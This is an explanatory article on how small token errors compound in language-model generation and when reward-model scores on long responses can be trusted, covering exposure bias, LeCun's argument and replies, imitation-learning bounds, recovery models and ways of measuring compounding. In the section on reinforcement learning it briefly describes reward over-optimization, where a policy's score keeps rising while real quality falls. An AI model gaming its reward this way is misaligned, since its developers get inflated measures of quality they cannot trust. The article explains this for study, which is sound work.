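# Error accumulation in language model generation, and when reward scores on long responses can be trusted

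## How language models write text and reward models score it

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model takes the prompt and everything it has written so far as input, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and picks one. That token is added to the input for the next step. A small deviation early in a response can therefore affect everything after it, and researchers have disagreed for about a decade over how much damage this does.

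Developers often train language models using a second program, called a reward model, which takes a finished response and returns a single number estimating how much people would like it. The reward model learned to do this from a limited collection of responses. It still returns a score for text unlike that collection, but the score may mean very little. Anyone judging a long response therefore has to check the text and its score separately for errors.

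### One token at a time

Call the prompt x and the response y, made up of tokens y_1 to y_T. The prefix at step t is the prompt plus all the response tokens before position t, which the usual notation shortens to y_<t. What the model computes is the next-token distribution p(y_t | x, y_<t), and the probability of the whole response is the product of these terms:

p(y | x) = ∏ p(y_t | x, y_<t), with t running from 1 to T.

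This is the chain rule of probability. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and, for simplicity, that every word is one token. The model gives "It" a probability of 0.5 as the first word, "is" a probability of 0.9 after "It", and "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 after "It is". The response "It is Canberra" then has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. If "Sydney" has 0.15 in the last position, "It is Sydney" comes to 0.0675. (Real responses also close with a special end-of-sequence token, which has a probability of its own.)

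Mathematically, there is no reason to blame the word-by-word procedure itself for the mistakes language models make. A product of next-token probabilities can represent any distribution over whole sequences, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods. They argue that, from a purely statistical point of view, producing one word after another matters no more for a model than for a human speaker. A model with exactly the right next-token probabilities would produce text with exactly the right distribution at any length, but problems start when those probabilities are slightly inaccurate.

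The product also shrinks with length, so a very low total probability for a long response is not a sign of a fault. If each of 500 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of roughly 10⁻²³.

To pick a token, the software can draw at random according to the probabilities, always take the most probable token (greedy decoding), or do something in between, as many systems do. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) describes the common methods. Low-temperature sampling raises each probability to a power greater than one and rescales the results to sum to one. In the example, if "Melbourne" has the remaining 5%, a power of 2 lowers "Sydney" from 15% to about 3.4%. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability passes a chosen level. All of these methods favor tokens to which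 the model already assigns a high probability, so they help only when the right token is one of them. If "Sydney" had started at 60%, a lower temperature would have made the mistake more frequent.

### Training prefixes and generated prefixes

The probabilities come from training on a very large body of text, most of it written by people. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the standard objective, which is to adjust the model's parameters to minimize the sum of −log p(y_t | x, y_<t) over every position in the text, where y_t is the token that actually comes next. At each position the model conditions on the true preceding tokens, even if it would have picked different ones. This is called teacher forcing. A document that reads "It is Canberra, a planned city" therefore gives the model practice in continuing from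 "It is Canberra" but not from "It is Sydney".

During generation, the model conditions on its own earlier tokens. In the example, it follows "It is" with "Sydney" about one time in seven, and then has to continue a prefix that may be rare or absent in the training text. This mismatch between training on human-written prefixes and generating from the model's own is called exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to two papers from 2015 and 2016. The concern is that an unfamiliar context makes a poor next token more likely, that token makes the context more unfamiliar, and the text drifts. The paper also reports an active dispute over how much this matters in practice, with published work on both sides.

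The definition covers only the mismatch, not whether errors then grow. An error is recoverable if the model can still return to a correct or typical continuation, as in "It is Sydney, or rather, Canberra."

Recovery often fails, though. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then an explanation containing at least one false claim. When asked about these mistakes separately, the models could identify many of them (67% for ChatGPT and 87% for GPT-4). This suggests that they made most of the false claims because the wrong answer was already in the prefix, not because they lacked the knowledge. Exposure bias may not fully explain this, because people who have committed themselves to a wrong answer often argue for it too. If human text tends to continue this way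 after a wrong answer, then the prefix is familiar to the model, and a faithful imitation of human writing would contain the same error.

### One score for a whole response

To build a reward model, a developer first collects comparisons. Annotators (people or, increasingly, other language models) look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer then takes an existing language model, adds a small layer that outputs a single number, and trains it on the marked pairs. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons, connects the scores to the choices:

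P(y_1 preferred to y_2 | x) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and σ turns any number into a probability. If the reward model gives "It is Canberra" a score of 2.0 and "It is Sydney" a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers "Canberra" is σ(1.5), about 0.82. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the annotator's actual choice, which is 0.20 if the annotator chose "Canberra" and 1.70 if the annotator chose "Sydney". Lowering the average loss over all pairs raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

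The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both does not change the result. A score of 2.0 is therefore informative only when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

In the usual design, as Lambert describes it, the reward model processes the prompt and the complete response, then computes a single score from its internal state at the last token. That state can depend on every earlier token, but the score doesn't show which tokens raised or lowered it. A 2,000-token answer gets one number whether it contains a false sentence or is flawless. Other designs give more detail. Process reward models score each step of a chain of reasoning, and outcome reward models estimate at every token whether the final answer will be correct. By itself, the term "reward model" usually refers to the Bradley–Terry kind.

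The set of comparisons is small relative to the text used to train a language model. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system whose approach later systems followed, the reward model's data covered 33,000 prompts. The underlying network had already been trained on a vast amount of other text, so an unusual phrase may not be new to it as language, but it learned how to score text only from the comparisons.

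Reinforcement learning uses that score to train the language model, which is called the policy during training. The policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an optimizer makes the tokens of better-than-average responses more probable and those of worse ones less so. The whole response usually counts as one action with one reward, so a bad token in a high-scoring response can become more probable along with the good ones. A KL penalty limits how far the policy's next-token distribution moves from that of its starting version. The cycle then repeats with fresh responses from the updated policy. Exposure bias in the sense above does not arise at this stage, because the policy trains on prefixes it generated itself. But a different mismatch can develop as the policy's responses keep changing while the reward model's training responses stay fixed. Past some point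 the score can keep rising while real quality falls, which is called reward over-optimization. By 2026 this kind of training is one stage among several. For mathematics and code, developers often use an automatic check of the answer in place of a reward model.

### Three ways a token can be "off"

A token can be factually or logically wrong, improbable in the text the generator learned from, or improbable in the responses the reward model learned from. For the last sense, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the reinforcement learning term "behavior policy", written β, to mean the next-token distribution of those responses. A token is supported if β gives it more than zero probability after its prefix (in practice, more than some small threshold). A response is unsupported if it contains at least one unsupported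 token.

These properties often go together, but each can occur without the other two.

A token can be factually wrong but otherwise ordinary. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, but his birthday is in autumn. Each answer is an ordinary date that would hardly stand out in a web page or a collection of chat responses. Such errors can occur without an earlier mistake to trigger them. Kalai and colleagues prove that training produces them even when the training text contains no errors. For facts that follow no pattern, they expect a model after its first stage of training to be wrong at least as often as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays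 wrong.

Lambert prints a pair of responses that show how a token can be improbable only for the generator. The prompt is an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, trained only to continue text, carries on as a web page might, with a comma after "George W. Bush" and then the governor of Florida. Tülu 3 405B, a version with further training as an assistant, replies "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006." The "was" in this reply is odd as a continuation of the prompt and would be rare in web text at that point. But the reply is true, and its wording is normal in the assistant-style answers from which reward models learn.

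For the remaining case, suppose a user asks for a function that reverses a list, and the model writes a correct one in Haskell, a programming language that is fairly common on the web. But if every programming answer in the reward model's comparisons was in Python, the first token that could only be Haskell has almost no probability under β.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that models would do worse when the correct answer is improbable text, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant, and its experiments supported this. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes one case in which GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. GPT-4 is an old model, but the result clearly shows the bias toward probable text. An answer's improbability is much weaker evidence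 that the answer is wrong. Zenn and Geiping compared probability with correctness on six benchmarks. Across different questions in the same benchmark, answers with higher probability were often more likely to be right, most strongly in mathematics. Among repeated answers to one question, they found no consistent relationship, so probability is not a reliable guide to which of several answers to the same prompt to trust.

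### Two claims about a single token

Dai and colleagues argue that because a language model builds each token on the ones before it, any unsupported token (one outside β) leads to errors that accumulate through the response and "invalidate the reward model". *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) states just as categorically about generation that a model's behavior "inevitably degenerates into hallucination" where the training data offer no support. Lambert writes more mildly that a single suboptimal token shifts the prefix slightly away from what the model knows and makes another error more likely.

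The claim that one out-of-support token can make a whole response unreliable combines two different claims, and even the meaning of "support" differs between them.

The claim about the text is that once a model generates a token that takes the prefix outside the model's training text, the following tokens are more likely to be wrong. The proposed cause is that each generated token becomes part of the input for the next. Examining what the model writes after such a token would test the claim.

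The claim about the score is that once a response contains a token outside β, the reward model's score stops tracking which responses people would prefer. The feedback loop cannot be the direct cause, because a reward model generates nothing and only processes completed text. If errors build up inside it, this is because its internal state at the last token depends on the odd token and on all the later tokens, which it processes with the odd token in context. The design allows this buildup but does not guarantee it. Testing the claim means comparing the scores with a better judge's verdicts on the same responses.

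Either claim can be true of a response when the other is false. The Haskell function is correct but may get a meaningless score. The answer "It is Sydney" is wrong, but a reward model scores it properly by ranking it below "It is Canberra".

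## Estimating how fast small errors add up over a response

If a model picks a wrong token once in a hundred or a thousand times, the damage to a long response depends mostly on what happens after the mistake. Researchers have calculated that damage under several different assumptions. The calculations below all concern errors in the text, not in its reward score.

### When one wrong token spoils the whole response

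The best-known calculation comes from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then at Meta. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, draws all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Each new token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree. If there is no way back, a response of n tokens is correct with probability

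P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

With e = 0.01 and n = 100, this comes to 0.99^100, or 37%. To find the length at which success falls to one half, set (1 − e)^n equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e).

If each token independently has probability e of being wrong, an n-token response has no errors with probability (1 − e)^n. This probability falls to one half at about 69 tokens for e = 0.01 and 693 tokens for e = 0.001. For small e, dividing 0.7 by e gives nearly the same lengths. The expected number of errors is e times n. When e is small, about 37% of responses are correct if that number is 1, and about 5% are if it is 3. For a 2,000-token response to have a 90% chance of being correct, e has to be about 0.000053, or one wrong token in 19,000.

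Halving the per-step error rate e roughly doubles the length a model can manage. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same algebra in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue for optimism. If a model has step accuracy p and must succeed at rate s, the achievable length is ln(s)/ln(p). Raising p from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable length about ten times greater. Whether the formula justifies optimism about long responses therefore depends on how long developers can keep cutting e.

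Miranda (2026) lists the assumptions in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable. LeCun accepts that independence is doubtful. He called it "a very strong assumption" in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), and by September 2025 his slide stated the assumption next to the formula, according to the news site PPC Land.

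But the formula doesn't require errors to be independent if e is the probability that the next token is wrong when everything before it is right, because the chain rule then gives the product directly. One error may well make the next more likely, but by then the response has already failed. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes this point about its own bound for multi-step reasoning, even though its measurements show more errors after a wrong step than after a correct one.

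Independence does matter if someone estimates e by counting every wrong token. Suppose 100 responses of 100 tokens each contain 100 wrong tokens in total. The average error rate is 1%, so the formula gives about 37 flawless responses. But if all the errors fall in ten of the responses, 90 are flawless. Counting only the first error in each response fixes this, provided the total is divided by the number of tokens up to and including those errors, plus all the tokens in flawless responses. The estimate then drops to about 0.1%, and the formula correctly gives about 90% flawless responses.

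### When everything after the first error goes wrong

The formula (1 − e)^n gives the chance that a response has no errors, but a reader may also want to know how much of a flawed response is usable. An older result from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions, helps with this second question. Language model training has the same form if we treat the human writer as the expert, the prefix as the situation, and the next token as the action.

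*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that when a program is trained to imitate an expert, the loss from its errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the theorem. If the program errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, then its total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. For a language model, ε is the error rate on human-written prefixes. The bound covers the worst case because the theorem assumes nothing about how the model behaves on other prefixes.

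Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, sketch where the square comes from. For the first error to occur at step t, the program must get t − 1 steps right and then one wrong, which has probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never gets back on course, it loses that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Multiplying the two and adding over all t gives the expected number of lost steps:

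L = Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (T − t + 1), with t running from 1 to T.

There is an easier way to add this up. Step t is a loss whenever the first error came at or before t, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Summing these probabilities gives

L = T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^T) / ε.

At ε = 0.001, the program loses about 4.9 steps in 100 and 18.8 in 200. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss because there are twice as many chances to make a first error, and each first error ruins twice as many steps on average. While εT is small, L is close to εT²/2, about half the theorem's limit. Growth slows as responses get longer, since the loss can't exceed T. At T = 1,000 the loss is 368 steps, and in much longer responses nearly every step is lost.

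LeCun's formula describes the same process but gives the share of responses that contain no error. At ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, that share is about 90%. In the other 10%, the first error ruins slightly more than half of the response on average.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no learner can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even one that can consult the expert during training. Their proof relies on situations the learner has never encountered and knows nothing about. A language model is usually in a better position, because what it learns from one prefix carries over to similar ones. Rajaraman and colleagues also point out that plain imitation perfectly solves the example Ross and Bagnell used to demonstrate quadratic growth after a single demonstration. For models trained with the −log p objective, later work such as *Is Behavior Cloning All You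 Need?* (2024) gives more favorable bounds under certain conditions.

### When the model can recover

The quadratic growth depends on the program never recovering from a mistake. Ross and colleagues prove a second theorem for cases in which a mistake loses at most u steps, because the expert could take over and return to a normal course. The extra loss is then at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to the length T. Here ε is the error rate in the situations the program itself creates, so a low error rate on human-written prefixes isn't enough to apply the theorem.

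A simple model makes the effect of recovery easy to calculate. At each step the text is either on track or off track. From on track it goes off with probability ε, and from off track it returns with probability r. Let q be the long-run share of steps off track. Over a long text, departures and returns must balance, so (1 − q)ε = qr, which gives

q = ε / (ε + r).

With ε = 0.001 and r = 0.1, q is about 1%, and each departure lasts ten tokens on average. For a response that starts on track, the expected number of tokens off track is as follows.

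| Recovery probability r | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no recovery) | 4.9 | 18.8 | 368 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 10.9 | 83 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 9.8 |

Recovery helps only if it is quick relative to the length of the response. If r is as small as ε, the loss is 4.7 tokens in 100 and 17.7 in 200, hardly better than with no recovery. (This case gives exactly the sum in a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, which Ross and colleagues cite to show that quadratic growth really can happen.)

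Neither probability has to be constant. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the same two states for chains of reasoning, but with a separate "break" and "repair" probability for every step. Errors may also make further errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) approximates this by adding to each step's failure probability a fixed multiple, c, of the failure probabilities of all earlier steps. If the failure probability after correct steps is a constant q₀, the failure probability at step t is q₀(1 + c)^(t−1). With q₀ = 0.001 and c = 0.01, the expected number of failures is 0.17 in 100 steps and 0.63 in 200, compared with 0.1 and 0.2 when c is zero. These values of c and q₀ are illustrative, as the paper does not fit either to data. The approximation also leaves out recovery and becomes inaccurate as the probabilities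 approach one.

Recovery doesn't raise the probability that all T tokens are right, which is still (1 − ε)^T. With an error rate of ε = 0.001 and a recovery rate of r = 0.1 per token, only 37% of 1,000-token responses stay on track throughout, but 99% are on track at the last token.

### LeCun's argument and the replies

LeCun draws a much stronger conclusion than the formula supports. His slides call language models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The podcast's host, Lex Fridman, asked whether models might be pulled toward the truth, since true statements are presumably common in the training data. LeCun said no, arguing that developers can fine-tune a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but the set of possible prompts is so large that training covers only a tiny part of it. This may be a fair worry, but it is about unfamiliar prompts rather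 than length, so it would apply equally to a one-word answer.

The blog post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a better defense of the length argument, from a commenter called Razied, and then disagrees with it. Razied's example is a model that plays chess and comments on the game, and at some point writes that the queen was captured when it wasn't. Chess books don't contain this kind of mistake, so the model has no examples of how to continue after one, and it carries on as if the capture had happened. Preventing this would take a vast collection of model mistakes followed by corrections, which Razied thought was unlikely ever to exist. In the terms used above, r is small because the training text rarely shows how to recover from an error. That is plausible for chess commentary, but much less so for spelling or grammar, where human text contains plenty of slips followed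 by normal sentences.

The essayist Gwern replied that LeCun was "trivially wrong", because a model that reasons step by step before answering can write down a wrong result and then correct it. The probability of a correct final answer can therefore fall and then rise. This disproves the assumption that models can never recover from an error, at least for tasks in which only the final answer counts. The argument does not establish how often models recover, and it does not apply when every token has to be right.

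A commenter then tried to defend the argument without using (1 − e)^n. Let p be the distribution of human text and q the model's. A typical n-token sample from the model is less probable under p than typical human text is, by a factor of exp(−nτ), where τ = D_KL(q‖p) + H(q) − H(p). D_KL measures how much the two distributions differ, and H is the average unpredictability per token. The commenter argued that the model has to generalize further beyond its training data as the text gets longer.

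The commenter assumed that τ is always positive, but a model that strongly favors probable tokens can write text that is more probable than typical human writing. Even when τ is positive, the text may be fine. For example, a model that writes "begin" where most people write "start" will produce documents that become less probable as they get longer, even though every sentence makes sense. The post's author replied along similar lines that what matters is how good each next token is given the prefix, not the probability of the whole sequence.

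Much of the disagreement is about how to define e. If e is the probability of any wrong token, it is easy to measure, but the assumption of no recovery is false for much ordinary text. LeCun's slides instead define e as the probability of a token after which no acceptable answer is possible, which rules out recovery by definition. Such tokens may be very rare, because a model can nearly always correct itself, for example by adding "or rather, Canberra". The slides give no evidence that e, defined this way, is large or stays constant as a text grows.

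LeCun still thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level AI, and Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (July 2026) that he considered them a dead end. But his emphasis has shifted. In October he told an audience in Seoul that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, and that the difficulty lies in the physical world (凤凰网, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026, relaying a report in The Korea Herald). Programs and proofs are long texts in which a single error can be fatal, so his statement is hard to reconcile with a general claim that long outputs must fail.

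### When a few tokens carry most of the risk

Another reply to LeCun challenges the idea that all tokens are equally risky. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, separate "key" tokens from the rest. Key tokens include factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic, where the right choice depends on distant context or on knowledge of the world. Grammar and the nearby words largely settle the others. If k of the n tokens are key, the model is

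P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k).

Dividing tokens into key tokens and others makes little difference by itself if the average error rate stays the same. Suppose a 100-token response has 9 key tokens, each wrong with probability 10.1%, and 91 others, each wrong with probability 0.1%. The average error rate is 1%, as in LeCun's example. The two-rate formula gives a success probability of 35%, slightly lower than the 37% from the uniform formula. As long as most tokens are fairly safe, the success probability depends almost entirely on the expected number of errors.

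Arbuzov and colleagues describe a slower decay, which depends on the further assumption that k grows more slowly than n. Every row of the table below starts at 100 tokens, of which 9 are key tokens with a 10% error rate each and all other tokens are assumed correct. This gives a 39% success probability at 100 tokens.

| How key tokens grow | Key tokens in 400 | Success | Key tokens in 10,000 | Success |
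|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 36 | 2% | 900 | practically 0 |
| With the square root of length | 18 | 15% | 90 | 0.008% |
| With the logarithm of length | 11.7 | 29% | 18 | 15% |
| Not at all | 9 | 39% | 9 | 39% |

The error rate on the other tokens also has to fall almost to zero. If it stays at 0.1%, a 10,000-token response with only nine key tokens succeeds 0.002% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues do assume that this error rate falls toward zero as context accumulates.

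Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that k grows slowly, reasoning that even a book-length argument needs only a limited number of critical decisions. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Their most direct evidence is a 2024 study by Fang and colleagues, in which about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended significantly on distant context. But if that share is fixed, k grows in proportion to n, as in the top row of the table. Arbuzov and colleagues also describe k/n as "small and stable", which contradicts their hypothesis. In addition, Fang and colleagues identified tokens that need distant context, which are not necessarily the tokens that models get wrong.

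The indirect evidence doesn't settle the matter either. Taking a majority vote over several sampled answers raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Uniform errors could produce such a gain, although Arbuzov and colleagues argue that they could not. If 37% of samples reach the right answer and the wrong ones scatter over dozens of different answers, the right answer wins the vote, whichever tokens caused the failures. Arbuzov and colleagues also cite a method that discards 99% of the stored context and loses less than 1.5% in accuracy. This shows that a model can work from a compressed record of what came before, but it doesn't show how many critical decisions a longer output contains.

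The two-rate model still helps us decide what to count. In a factual answer, counting claims gives a much better estimate than counting tokens.

### Choosing a formula for a task

If each of the n steps in a formal proof has a chance e of being invalid, (1 − e)^n is the right starting point for estimating the chance that the whole proof is valid. The same formula is the right starting point for code that must pass every test. The error rate e should include only errors that matter for the task. Majumdar (2026) observes in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that any deviation is a failure when the output has to match a reference token by token, but a measure based on meaning doesn't penalize a paraphrase. A program with different variable names can pass the same tests, so the names shouldn't count as errors.

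An automatic checker can greatly raise the estimated chance that a long response is correct. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. Without a checker, the whole proof is correct 0.5% of the time. If a checker catches every invalid step immediately and the model may try each step up to three times, the chance of failing at a given step drops to 0.1%, and the proof succeeds 95% of the time. The 95% figure is optimistic because it assumes that the attempts are independent and that a valid step never leads to a dead end. Miranda proposes testing whether the two-state recovery model fits systems with a checker better than (1 − e)^n does.

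Majumdar argues that code suffers less from accumulating errors than poetry does, because most dependencies in code are short-range, while one bad line can spoil a whole poem. The paper's bounds allow exponential decay in both cases, so they don't establish this difference, and a local error in code can still make the whole program fail. Majumdar is more convincing on checking, since software can test types and brackets as the model writes, but nobody can judge whether a line suits the poem until the rest of the poem exists.

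In a long chain of reasoning with one final answer, mistakes are harmless if the model corrects them. The text only needs to be on track at the end, and the probability of that is about r/(ε + r).

An essay can contain a weak sentence and still be good, so the share of text that is off track is more informative than the chance that it has no errors. The recovery model applies if mistakes stay local. If the essay builds on a false premise, r is close to zero and the Ross–Bagnell sum is the better guide. For a 1,000-token essay with ε = 0.001, the recovery model gives about 10 off-track tokens when r = 0.1, while the Ross–Bagnell sum gives about 368. Because these estimates differ so much, a reader learns most by finding the first serious mistake and checking whether the text gets back on track afterwards.

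The calculation is simplest for a list of unrelated facts. If each of 40 facts has a 2% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong facts is 0.8, and 45% of such lists are perfect. Doubling the list to 80 facts doubles the expected number to 1.6, so the errors add up but do not compound. Obscure facts, such as the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues discuss, should be given a higher error rate than well-known ones. The expected number of errors is then the sum of the separate rates, and the probability of a perfect list is the product of the separate chances of being right. If each entry builds on the one before, as in a running total, the Ross–Bagnell sum applies again.

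## Measuring whether errors compound in a given model

A tester can measure whether a mistake in the prefix makes further mistakes more likely, and how quickly the model recovers, by using a task in which a program can check every part of a long answer. The tester first plots accuracy by position, then replaces the model's prefix with a correct or a corrupted one and compares the continuations. The plot is a useful start, but showing that errors compound requires replacing the prefix.

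### Choosing a task and plotting accuracy

A suitable task has a long answer made of small units, each with one correct value that a program can compute in advance, such as the entries of a matrix or the items of an ordered list. Ideally, a mistake in one unit does not change the correct value of the next one.

In a running total, one mistake can make every later total wrong even if the model adds correctly from then on. Suppose the true totals are 57, 47 and 60, and the model writes 60, 50 and 63. It made one mistake and then added correctly twice, but comparing totals counts three errors. Scoring the change from each total to the next counts only one. However, if the model corrects its mistake by writing 47 after 60, the change is −13 instead of −10, so this method counts the correction as an error. Testers who want to measure recovery should therefore record both scores.

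Similarly, if a model skips one item in a list, all later items appear one position too early, and a position-by-position comparison marks nearly all of them wrong. Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, asked models to copy meaningless text, replacing certain words according to a list of rules and leaving the rest unchanged. In answers from GPT-4o mini, a line-by-line comparison marked as damaged many words that should have stayed unchanged, but 74% of these marked words came after the answer had lost the structure of the source text. Kutomanov therefore aligns the answer with the reference word by word to separate losing one's place from applying a rule wrongly, two errors that look the same on a simple plot of accuracy by position.

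The tester runs a few hundred prompts and plots, for each position, the share of responses in which the unit at that position is correct. A flat line means the error rate is steady, as in the formula (1 − e)^n. Compounding would make the line fall, but so would other things. Later parts of the task may be harder. A longer context may reduce accuracy even if everything in it is correct, because the model has more text to search for what it needs. If responses differ in length, only the long ones reach the later positions, and these may come from the hardest prompts.

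Shuffling the order of independent items removes differences in difficulty between early and late positions, but it doesn't separate the effect of length from that of past mistakes, because both length and the number of past mistakes increase as the response goes on.

Sorting responses by the number of mistakes so far doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard. Each unit is correct 95% of the time on easy prompts and 50% of the time on hard ones, regardless of earlier mistakes. The next unit is then correct 79% of the time after a correct unit and 54% after a wrong one. The whole difference arises because mistakes are more common on hard prompts.

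### Replacing the prefix

To test for compounding directly, the tester has the model produce one unit, say unit 100, several times, each after a different version of the first 99 units: the model's own, one with every mistake corrected, and others with a chosen share of the units wrong. The prompt, position and length are the same each time, so a difference in accuracy must come from the change in the prefix.

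Suppose accuracy is 98% on the first unit, 90% on unit 100 after the corrected prefix, and 75% on unit 100 after the model's own prefix. Of the 23-point fall, 15 points come from mistakes in the prefix and 8 from length or harder content. These differences can be misleading when samples are small. With 100 responses in each group, the standard error of a difference between 90% and 80% is 5 points, and with 400 it is 2.5. Using the same prompts in every group usually makes the comparison more precise.

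A variation measures recovery by inserting a single error, letting the model continue for perhaps 50 units, and comparing the result with a continuation of the clean prefix. In the two-state model described earlier, where the text goes off track with probability ε and returns with probability r, the gap between the two continuations is multiplied by 1 − ε − r at every unit. With ε = 0.001 and r = 0.1, 34% of the gap remains after 10 units and 12% after 20. With r = 0.01, 80% remains after 20. If the gap widens instead, one mistake is leading to others, and the two-state model is wrong for that task.

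The inserted errors should resemble the model's real ones, so mistakes from its other responses to the same prompt are a better choice than random errors. A random error may confuse the model because it is odd rather than because it is wrong. The corrected prefix also affects the measurement, since its 99 correct units serve as worked examples of the task. The model may be more accurate after such a prefix than it would be with no examples.

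### Excess accumulated error in GPT-2

Arora and colleagues (2022) also looked for compounding, but without editing any prefix. They compared a model's error on human-written prefixes with its error on prefixes it generated itself. Since nobody knows the true probabilities of human text, they used a second language model, the "oracle", to stand in for the human writer. If o is the oracle's probability for the next token and p is the tested model's, the loss at a given prefix is the average of log(o/p) over all possible next tokens, weighted by o. The loss is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities.

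Let ε be the average loss per token on human-written prefixes and R the total loss over l tokens on the model's own prefixes. If the model's own prefixes do no extra harm, R equals lε. The excess accumulated error is the percentage by which R exceeds this amount:

excess = 100 × (R − lε) / (lε).

For example, a model with a loss of 0.2 per token on human text should have a total loss of 100 over 500 tokens. If its total loss on 500 tokens of its own text is 150, the excess is 50%.

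The test used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, as the model and a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles as the oracle. The model continued 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each to a maximum length of 512 tokens. The excess grew almost linearly with length. For greedy decoding, it was over 70% according to the plot's caption but 61% according to the paper's table of results. It was 39% for ordinary sampling and 25% for sampling at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent.

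Arora and colleagues call the growth of the total error near-quadratic, which overstates it. If the excess rises linearly from zero to 61%, going from half the length to the full length multiplies the total error by about 2.5. Linear growth in the total would multiply it by 2, and quadratic growth by 4.

In the same study, perplexity, the standard measure of a language model's quality on human text, predicted error accumulation poorly. It correlated at 0.9997 with the loss on human prefixes but only 0.40 with the loss per token on the model's own prefixes. A good score on human text is therefore weak evidence that a model will write well at length.

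Excess accumulated error measures disagreement with the oracle, not falsehood. One example prompt described an attempt to break through a naval blockade during the American Civil War. Greedy decoding kept repeating one sentence about the blockade, a failure the measure should detect. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2, which had the lowest excess error, produced a fluent story about the arrest of General Grant at the "Battle of Camp Amish". The oracle was also a small model, and its probabilities may mean little after a prefix this strange.

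Another experiment shows why the baseline has to come from text of the same length. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) trained a GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language, so they knew the true probability of every sentence. They then trained new models on a million sentences of this language and compared the new models' log-probabilities with the true ones on unseen sentences. For long sentences, the error was larger than the average error per token multiplied by the number of tokens.

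The new models' own mistakes can't have caused this apparent compounding, because the models only scored sentences drawn from the artificial language, so none of their errors were in the prefix. Long sentences must have been harder for them per token. Arora and colleagues avoid this problem by taking ε from human text up to the same length l.

### Running totals and self-conditioning

A model can fail at a long task because it lacks a fact, chooses the wrong steps, or makes a mistake while carrying them out. Sinha and colleagues removed the first two causes by supplying the knowledge and the plan. Each model received a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn of a conversation, the user named one or more words, and the model had to look up their values and add them to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total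 after both words is 57.

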